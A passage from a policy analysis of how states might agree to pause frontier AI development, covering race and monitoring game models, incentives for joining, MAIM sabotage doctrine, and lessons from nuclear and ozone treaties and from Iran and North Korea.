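When *m* is very large, luck hardly matters. If both states also know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses the same safety level as in the original model, which is its lead divided by enmity. The laggard's level is the leader's multiplied by one minus enmity. With enmity at 0.5 and a lead of 0.25, the leader's safety level is 0.5 and the laggard's is 0.25. If the leader let its lead shrink to 0.1, the levels would fall to 0.2 and 0.1. A country that slowed down to be safer could therefore take more risks later, when its rival was close, a response that Gan's model does not include.

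Emery-Xu and colleagues also qualify the finding that knowledge of a rival's capability makes a race more dangerous. Two states may take more risks if they learn that they are close in capability, but compete less if they learn that they are far apart. In their simulations, public information is safer than private information unless *m* is above about 6, the value at which a performance lead of 0.25 gives an 82% chance of winning.

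The missile race of the late 1950s is an example of secrecy making a state race harder. The US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, partly because Soviet leaders boasted about their production, so the United States built missiles quickly. When it discovered its mistake in 1961, the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Likewise, a slower American AI project might do little to calm a Chinese government that suspected the United States of running a faster one in secret.

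In another version, the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. Both states then invest less in safety, because each state's own care protects it less when the other can still cause a disaster. This resembles the case of an outside developer that makes its own critical attempt, and it suggests that Gan's leader might not keep up its safety effort once a reckless follower had come close.

It is less clear how a state behaves when it is well behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an earlier model of risky technology races, predicts that a weak laggard will not use a dangerous technology before it catches up with the leader, and that a stronger laggard will also wait if the two sides are only moderately hostile. But in the experiment described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, people took more risks when they were behind. If China behaves as the model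 predicts, Gan overstates the danger from it during the early part of an American pause, but if it behaves like the people in the experiment, the danger could be greater than Gan estimates.

A rival might also pause for selfish reasons. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could push countries toward a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, each country either pauses completely or races with a 15% risk of catastrophe. The choice depends largely on the winner's advantage, which ranges from nothing to complete control over the loser. A rival that expects to be controlled by the winner if it loses has a strong reason to race, even at that risk.

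## What could persuade outside states to join?

To stop racing and join an agreement, a state would have to believe that joining would leave it better off and that its rivals would comply. Inducements can make joining more attractive, but confidence that rivals will comply depends largely on monitoring.

### What a state gives up and what it fears

The drawbacks of joining depend on how much AI a state already has. Under the MIRI draft, the United States would give up its technological lead, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, and both it and China would risk exposing secrets to each other's inspectors. According to MIRI, a country that withdrew would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralize its large chip clusters, and the remaining members could still act against it if it then raced to develop advanced AI. A country with no frontier developer would have much less AI development to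 stop, but it would have to register its chips and help pay for monitoring. MIRI expects small countries to hesitate over this expense, which is large relative to their economies.

A large state's main fear is that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate everyone else. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) compares its own ranking of the possible outcomes with the ranking held by supporters of racing. The numbers in both rankings show only the order of preference.

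| Outcome for a state | Value to supporters of racing | Value to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
|---|---|---|
| It races and its rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back and its rival races | 0 | 0 |

With the first set of values, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum value racing less because it makes catastrophe more likely and the winner might not be able to dominate the loser. They also think cooperation has benefits of its own. With their values, a state does best by holding back as long as it expects its rival to do the same, which is called a stag hunt. A government that accepted the first set of values would need a reward or a credible threat to stop racing, while one that accepted the second would mainly need reassurance that its rival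 would hold back too.

### What members could offer

MIRI's proposal would give members access to shared compute for socially beneficial uses, and Forethought's allied project would offer cheap access to its models to countries that stop frontier training. At a UN-backed summit in Barbados in November 2026, participants proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

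The main objection to shared access is that it spreads dangerous capability. A regional pool of 1,000 H100s would cost about $31 million at the 2025 price and could reach the MIRI draft's training ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month. Remote access to an inspected data center would be safer, because the host could monitor the work and cut off a member that cheated. But members could still distill any model they could query. Access to models is also a weak incentive to join as long as developers publish strong open-weight ones. A country that can download Kimi K3 for free would gain only the few months of progress beyond it by joining.

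**A share of the economic gains**, such as the equity Forethought would offer, would compensate a rival more directly for what it gives up. But most of the profits would arrive years later, when the countries that had accepted could no longer quickly restart their own programs, and the controlling members could then change the terms. MIRI's plan has less to share because it would halt the development that is supposed to produce the profits.

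MIRI also proposes **technical and financial help** for lower-income countries, with the United States, China and other large economies paying for much of the early monitoring. The Barbados summit's final statement asked governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. However, engineers who learn to run a national data center could use the same skills to run a forbidden training program in it. Help with chip registers and inspections carries less of this risk.

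Scher and colleagues list **security** among the possible benefits of membership but give no details. Japan or South Korea might value an American promise of protection against a country that broke the agreement. Such promises can fail. In 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders as it gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia invaded 20 years later. An American guarantee would be worth even less to China, which fears the United States most. Limits on the American program would protect China better, provided China could check them itself.

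UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants countries exposed to AI to have a voice in decisions about it, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). The founding members of Forethought's project would have votes but could not outvote the United States. Scher and colleagues might eventually add other states with significant power over AI development to their Executive Council, but they want few members because rules become harder to change as more governments have to agree. That concern is serious for training limits, which new algorithms could make obsolete within months, but it is a weaker reason to exclude small states from decisions about who gets compute or money.

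Finally, MIRI proposes **trade limits on non-members**. Members would ban imports of non-members' AI services and refuse to supply them with chips or chipmaking equipment. One purpose is to protect companies inside the agreement from competitors that save money by neglecting safety. But a large non-member with its own chips and customers could survive these limits and retaliate. Import bans might also violate World Trade Organization rules.

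### What worked for nuclear weapons and the ozone layer

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which nearly every country has joined, is the best-known bargain of this kind. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the five nuclear powers the treaty recognizes promised to pursue disarmament. All members kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology and promised to help one another obtain it.

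The promise of peaceful nuclear technology probably wasn't the main reason countries joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, since only about 30 generate nuclear power. Security mattered more to several of the countries that could have built a bomb. West Germany, Japan and South Korea relied on American protection, and the United States pressed all three to join. South Korea started a secret weapons program in the 1970s but dropped it after the United States threatened to withdraw support. India, Pakistan and Israel, which all had hostile neighbors, refused to sign.

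Civilian nuclear technology also helped some countries move toward a bomb. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in a 2009 study that countries with more civilian nuclear cooperation agreements were more likely to start weapons programs, especially if they faced security threats. The main supplier countries later agreed to export only to states that opened all their nuclear sites to inspection. In 2008 they exempted India, which gained much of the benefit of belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty without joining it. An AI coalition that sold its best models to outsiders would likewise give them less reason to join.

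AI has one advantage over nuclear power as an incentive to join, because a country can use a model whose weights never leave the owner's data center, whereas it can't run its electricity grid on a reactor that stays abroad.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, used both payments and trade restrictions. Members stopped buying the chemicals from non-members, and later products that contained them, such as refrigerators. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the members created a fund to cover these countries' additional costs, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

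The economist Scott Barrett explains this success in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). No world government can force states to obey a treaty, so a treaty must be self-enforcing, meaning no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by staying out. Environmental treaties often fail this test because outsiders get cleaner air without paying for it. In Barrett's simplest models, only a few countries join even when everyone would gain a great deal from full cooperation.

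Trade restrictions can persuade states to join by making it more expensive to stay out as membership grows. Suppose that joining a treaty costs each of ten countries 3 units, while an outsider loses 0.5 units of trade for every member. If four countries have joined, an outsider loses only 2 units, so it stays out and the existing members have a reason to leave. If eight have joined, an outsider loses 4 units, so the last two join as well. The tipping point is six members, when staying out costs as much as joining. The Montreal Protocol guarded against starting too small by taking effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled, had ratified it.

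The fund made compliance affordable for poor countries, and the trade restrictions made it unprofitable to stay outside and supply the market that members had left. An AI agreement could use both, but the ozone problem was easier in other ways. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would bring the United States about $3.6 trillion in benefits and cost it $21 billion. The country would have benefited even if it had acted alone. Chemical companies also expected to sell substitutes. By contrast, a country that stops frontier AI alone may be overtaken, and nothing can fully replace the military advantage it might have gained. A ten-year grace period would also be dangerous, because a single critical attempt during that time could cause disaster.

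### When would both countries keep the agreement?

Gan asks whether an agreement to pause frontier AI could be self-enforcing. In Gan's game, two countries, a leader and a follower, each either pause or secretly advance. Survival adds 1 to each country's payoff, and control over the future adds another 4, which they split equally unless one advances unopposed. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Gan chose all these values for illustration.

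| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It advances alone | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both advance | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It pauses alone | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Without monitoring, both countries advance and get 1.0, although both would get 2.5 if they paused.

Monitoring has to make cheating unattractive. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts its own program and the cheat gets only 1.0. Otherwise it gets 3.2. Honest behavior, at 2.5, is at least as good as this gamble if the chance of being caught is at least:

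(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 32%

The chance of detection is 1 − e^(−*mw*), where *m* is the monitoring intensity, in expected findings per month, and *w* is the response window, the time in which a discovery is still early enough to matter. For the chance of detection to reach 32%, *mw* must be at least 0.383.

The burden of monitoring must also be small enough for both countries to accept. Monitoring at intensity *m* lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing. The highest acceptable intensity is therefore 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. At that intensity, the response window must be at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months.

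If the follower advances secretly, the window for detecting it is the time it needs to catch up with the leader, which is 12 months at the start of the pause. The window shrinks even while neither country's models improve, because each country's compute doubles every six months. A secret program that starts later has more chips and catches up faster, so inspectors have to work harder to detect it in time.

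| Months into the pause | Response window | Cost of enough monitoring | Payoff from cooperating, after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The window falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, both countries would rather race for a payoff of 1.0 than pay for enough monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, they could afford twice as much of it, and a window of 3.45 months would be enough. The agreement would then hold until at least month 31.8, when only 4.2 months of the planned 36-month pause would remain, so a secret program could not catch up before the leader was due to restart. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would need a window of 13.8 months and the agreement could not begin.

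In this game, a 32% chance of detection removes the incentive to cheat, but a government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. By Gan's formula, cutting the chance of successful cheating to 10% at the start of the pause would lower each country's payoff by about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

The dates also depend heavily on the invented values. When Gan substitutes the much higher risks from his own takeoff scenario, a race is at first so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart. Its threat to respond is therefore not credible. Safety research gradually makes a race more survivable, so the agreement can work from month 6.1, but only until month 10.4.

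Beliefs about risk could also turn the game into something like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's stag hunt. If both governments thought that a country advancing alone had a 34% chance of causing a catastrophe, instead of 20%, each would expect a payoff of only 2.5 from advancing alone. That is no more than it would get if both paused, so neither would be tempted to cheat. Convincing evidence of danger might therefore be more effective than any of the inducements, although both countries could still race out of mistrust.

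In the game, offering the follower more chips as an inducement could undermine the agreement. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. The agreement could not then start at the original cost of monitoring, though it could at half that cost.

A larger share of the gains works better, up to a point. If the agreement gave the follower 55% of control instead of 50%, while the shares in a race stayed equal, Gan's formulas imply that it would last about 25 months instead of 18.9, because the follower would have more to lose by cheating. At 57%, however, the leader would gain so little from the agreement that it would not accept the burden of the inspections needed to deter it from cheating. Gan also finds that committing the follower to the same safety research as the leader would extend the agreement to month 25.5.

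### Diplomacy in late 2026

No government is negotiating a pause of this kind. The talks between the United States and China are mainly about sharing information. The two governments set up a dialogue in September and were due to hold their next exchange by November (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). In mid-November they were still developing their channel for reporting incidents and planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

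Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump said the same day that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

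US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then announced that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions human control in general but not this agreement. Even if they did agree, a rule about how armies use AI would not limit the training of more capable models. Bessent also said that American companies had to keep their technological lead. The US government had tightened its chip controls the same week.

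Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December. Their trade truce expires on January 10, 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Ng quotes a consultant who thinks agricultural trade is easier to advance than AI or chip controls and could help build trust.

Other countries have started broader initiatives without the two leading powers, the United States and China. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security together with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The text has no deadlines or common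 limits on risk.

At the Barbados summit on November 23, Guterres asked UN members to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He also wanted countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses. Such a framework could build trust and give small states a voice, but it would not bind the strongest developers unless the US government dropped its opposition to global rules.

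### What might attract China, and what might attract a small state

China has little need for technical help or cheap access to foreign models. It would probably care most about proof that the American program had stopped and equal authority over the rules. The MIRI draft would provide both, since American and Chinese inspectors would work side by side and either government could veto decisions. China would get neither from Forethought's allied project, because the United States would keep training models and hold a majority of the votes.

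An offer to relax chip controls is less likely to work. According to Bessent, Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they can buy under license, because China is trying to build up its own supply. Better American chips would be more tempting, but they would shorten the response window. Washington could instead offer chips that stay in inspected data centers, but Beijing would have to be willing to depend on them.

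A small state without frontier developers has much less to give up and would be easier to attract. Shared compute, money for monitoring and a real say in the regime's decisions could be enough, especially if both the United States and China were members and refused to supply outsiders. In Barrett's terms, those two countries alone might be enough to pass the tipping point. A coalition without China would have less leverage, since a small state could turn to Chinese companies for models and eventually for chips.

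Even so, small states may not accept every limit. At the Barbados summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. An agreement could much more easily give states AI to use than allow them to build it.

Countries like Malaysia would have to give up more. Malaysia has no frontier developer but hosts large data centers that earn money from foreign customers, and an agreement might force it to turn some of those customers away. It could reasonably demand compensation or a guaranteed share of the permitted work. The coalition would have good reason to agree, because those data centers hold enough chips to be useful to a developer that refused to join.

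## Can sanctions, sabotage or threats stop those who refuse?

Some outsiders would turn down any offer. A coalition could threaten to punish them for trying to build frontier AI, but threats work only on governments that believe them. It could also deny them the means to build it, by cutting off their chips or wrecking their data centers. Denial works even on a government that doesn't fear punishment, provided the coalition can stop the project.

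Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a state values winning the race at 100 units and an attempt costs it 5. If the coalition can only stop the project, the attempt is worth making unless the chance of being stopped exceeds 95%. If the coalition also inflicts a loss of 100 units whenever it stops the project, the threshold falls to 47.5%. Punishment can therefore deter a state even when the coalition is less likely to stop the project, but a punishment that severe might mean war, and the state may doubt that the coalition would carry it out.

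### What the MIRI draft would allow

The draft by Scher and colleagues would require a member suspected of cheating to respond within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Executive Council could order an inspection, and the member would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. If the Council found a violation, it could demand extra monitoring, make the member give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". The Council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

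Protective Actions can target anyone, including countries that never signed. Except in emergencies, members must first try measures such as trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these fail, a member may hack the project, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by military force. The member needs credible evidence that the target is developing superintelligence in breach of the rules, or is about to. The action must be a last resort, necessary and proportionate. The member can't use the action to annex territory or change a government, and must state publicly what would lead it to stop. Other members promise not to retaliate.

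A member can strike without the Council's permission, and the Council reviews the action only afterwards. This saves time, but it means the state that wants to attack judges its own evidence. Scher and colleagues base the rule on the right of self-defense in the UN Charter. But the Charter refers to self-defense against an armed attack, and many governments would not accept that a training run is one. A country outside the agreement would also have made no promise not to retaliate.

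### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

States might sabotage one another's projects without any treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all others, perhaps even by neutralizing their nuclear weapons. Its rivals could not rely on promises of restraint, so they would disable the project before it succeeded. Governments that expected this would hesitate to seek such control.

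Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on stopping a project before it is finished, so it is mostly a form of denial. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not advocating attacks. To make it more stable, they want governments to agree on which projects are unacceptable, try mild sabotage before stronger measures, and let rivals verify what their data centers are doing.

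Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* breaks the prediction into three steps, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay the American project by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The steps are not fully independent because, as Delaney notes, China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back hard.

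### Would the threat of sabotage work?

A state can't stop a project in time if it underestimates how far the project has come. Arnold (2025) points out in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that chips and data centers are easier to watch than new algorithms, and that DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior US officials. Overestimating a project's progress could start a war. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a rival is making a real bid for dominance. If intelligence services detected 80% of real bids but raised a false alarm in 10% of the years without one, about 70% of their alarms would be false.

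Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. True, but a doctrine that legitimizes sabotage could also make governments quicker to act on a false alarm.

**Red lines** are also hard to draw clearly. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where everyone can recognize a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at AI systems that do AI research entirely by themselves, but a government could increase AI's share of the research gradually.

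Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can also deter. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on US infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how devastating it would have to be. Early, limited sabotage could show a rival that it had gone too far. Such warnings take time, and David Abecassis of MIRI has argued that fully automated research might reach superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months or years.

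**Dispersed or protected hardware** would make sabotage less effective. The table gives rough estimates of how much an attacker would have to destroy and how long a developer would take to recover its training capacity. It uses the earlier growth rates of 15-fold a year for compute and algorithms together and threefold for algorithms alone.

| Share of chips destroyed | Recovery if it keeps adding chips at the usual rate | Recovery if it can't replace them |
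|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 months | 8 months |
| 75% | 6 months | 15 months |
| 90% | 10 months | 25 months |

An attacker would thus need to destroy about three-quarters of a rival's chips to gain the six months in Delaney's definition, unless it could also block replacements. Sabotage works much better against a developer that depends on imported chips. In either case, the rival keeps its knowledge and any copies of its weights stored elsewhere.

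Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier data centers are currently too large and hot to bury easily, and that protecting them would take a developer time and money. Attacking their electricity supply instead might not shut them down. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a study of how US authorities could shut down an AI system, cites two recent events in which backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection.

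Even effective sabotage might not deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research institute RAND object that a state loses its program whether it gives it up or a rival destroys it, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still push the state toward less provocative methods and make it spend money on protection. If it kept going, others would at least know its intentions. These effects fall short of deterrence, but they may be enough for a coalition that mainly needs time.

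The greatest danger is escalation. Delaney lists possible measures ranging from cyberattacks and cut cables to assassinations, missile strikes and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere that would wreck electronics across a continent. He thinks China would probably start with the milder ones, which would leave time to negotiate. Arnold fears the opposite, because a state that expects an attack on its project has a reason to strike first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of an AI race, although they think carefully designed deterrence might be part of an alternative to racing.

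Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance is the aggressive act, and that sabotaging it is a form of self-defense. A government that believed its project was peaceful would be unlikely to agree. Delaney argues that the United States would be more likely to back down if China limited its own development at the same time. If the saboteur kept racing, its sabotage would look like an attempt to win the race.

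Strikes on data centers are already part of public debate. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reported that a new study called on the United States to begin preparing drills in response to China's AI development. The think tank CNAS (2026), which published the study, describes its recommendations more mildly, as ways to compete with China and cooperate where possible.

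### Would a national project become a target?

If MAIM describes the world correctly, a consolidated national project would be an obvious target. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang oppose an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence partly because they expect China to try to stop it rather than accept permanent inferiority. Delaney notes that Russia might have an even stronger motive because it can't otherwise compete in AI.

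A merger would also make sabotage easier. Suppose an attacker has an independent 50% chance of disabling any one developer. Its chance of disabling all five of five separate companies is about 3%, compared with 50% for a single merged project. A government could protect one project better and spread its data centers over several sites, and an attack on a state facility might bring a harsher response than an attack on a company. These advantages would have to be very large to outweigh the loss of four independent backups.

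Security advice also becomes contradictory. A project that wants to keep its lead needs the strongest possible protection for its weights. For people who prefer MAIM to an American race, Delaney lists the opposite policy of stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what a project is doing and disable it without missiles. He also suggests building data centers far from cities and military bases. A national project could hardly limit its cybersecurity in this way without making its models easier to steal.

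A project intended to slow development might escape attack if rivals could verify its limits.

### What coercion achieved in Iran and North Korea

MIRI cites Iran and North Korea as good examples of how the world can deal with countries that pursue dangerous technology. Iran's case only partly supports this claim, and North Korea's barely supports it.

An opposition group exposed Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and the UN imposed sanctions from 2006. The computer worm Stuxnet, reportedly a joint American and Israeli operation, destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges there around 2010, roughly a tenth of the total. Gunmen and bombers killed several Iranian nuclear scientists. Iran replaced the centrifuges, and by late 2013 it had installed about 19,000 and built another plant, Fordow, deep inside a mountain.

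The 2015 nuclear agreement held Iran back more than Stuxnet did. In return for sanctions relief, Iran gave up about 98% of its enriched uranium and put about two-thirds of its centrifuges into storage. The time it would need to make enough uranium for one bomb rose from two or three months to about a year. Sanctions probably helped persuade Iran to negotiate, but after the United States left the agreement in 2018 and reimposed them, Iran gradually abandoned the limits. In April 2021, two days after an explosion cut the power at Natanz, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade.

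By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of this uranium, enough for roughly ten bombs after further enrichment. Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites that month, and the United States joined nine days later. The war killed around 1,000 people in Iran and about 30 in Israel. American estimates of how long the strikes delayed Iran's nuclear program ranged from a few months to two years. Iran then suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer confirm where the uranium was.

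In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American preemption of Iran. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began another war on Iran. Coercion had kept Iran from building a nuclear bomb for more than two decades, but it required repeated attacks, with more force and less information over time.

North Korea froze its plutonium production in 1994 in exchange for fuel and a promise of two power reactors. The United States had considered bombing North Korea's reactor that year, but American commanders expected around half a million military casualties in the first three months of a war. The deal collapsed in 2002, North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in October 2006 it tested a bomb. The United States reportedly tried a version of Stuxnet there too, but could not get it into the isolated computers that ran the nuclear program.

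The UN made its sanctions on North Korea much tougher in 2016 and 2017. By South Korean estimates, the country's exports fell by 86% in 2018, which hurt many people who had nothing to do with weapons. The government kept its arsenal and raised money by other means, including stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from one exchange in 2025. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions and signed a defense treaty with North Korea. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that North Korea had about 50 warheads.

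Iran and North Korea could mine their own uranium and learned to enrich it, whereas few states can make advanced AI chips, so withholding supplies should work better against AI programs. But sanctions on Iran took nine years to produce an agreement, and a covert AI program might need only months for a large training run. The world has so far lived with a nuclear-armed North Korea, but a single attempt to build a dangerous AI system could do irreversible harm.

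### Which outsiders could coercion stop?

Private developers are the easiest to stop. Police can arrest them and seize their chips, and if they move abroad, a coalition can pressure the host country. A small state that imports its chips and has no nuclear weapons is also vulnerable, especially if both the United States and China refuse to supply it. The coalition would have to cut off the chips early, because punishment could come too late. Force is useful against a covert program only after someone has found the hardware.

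Nuclear weapons protect a state from air strikes, but it can still run short of chips. Without China's help, North Korea could probably not build a frontier model from its own resources, and Russia would struggle to. China would be harder to stop because it has nuclear weapons, a chip industry and several developers close to the frontier. Sanctions and cyberattacks might slow it down, but destroying most of its chips would require a large attack on its territory, which Chinese commanders might mistake for the start of an attempt to destroy China's nuclear weapons. The UN Security Council could not authorize such an attack because China has a veto.

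MIRI considers superintelligence more dangerous than nuclear war, so a government that shared this view might be willing to risk such a war to prevent it. But to deter China, it would have to convince Chinese leaders that its threat was serious. If they thought their project was safe, they would probably see the threat as a bluff or an attempt to keep China weak. If they came to share the fear, they would have their own reasons to stop, and the threat would matter much less.
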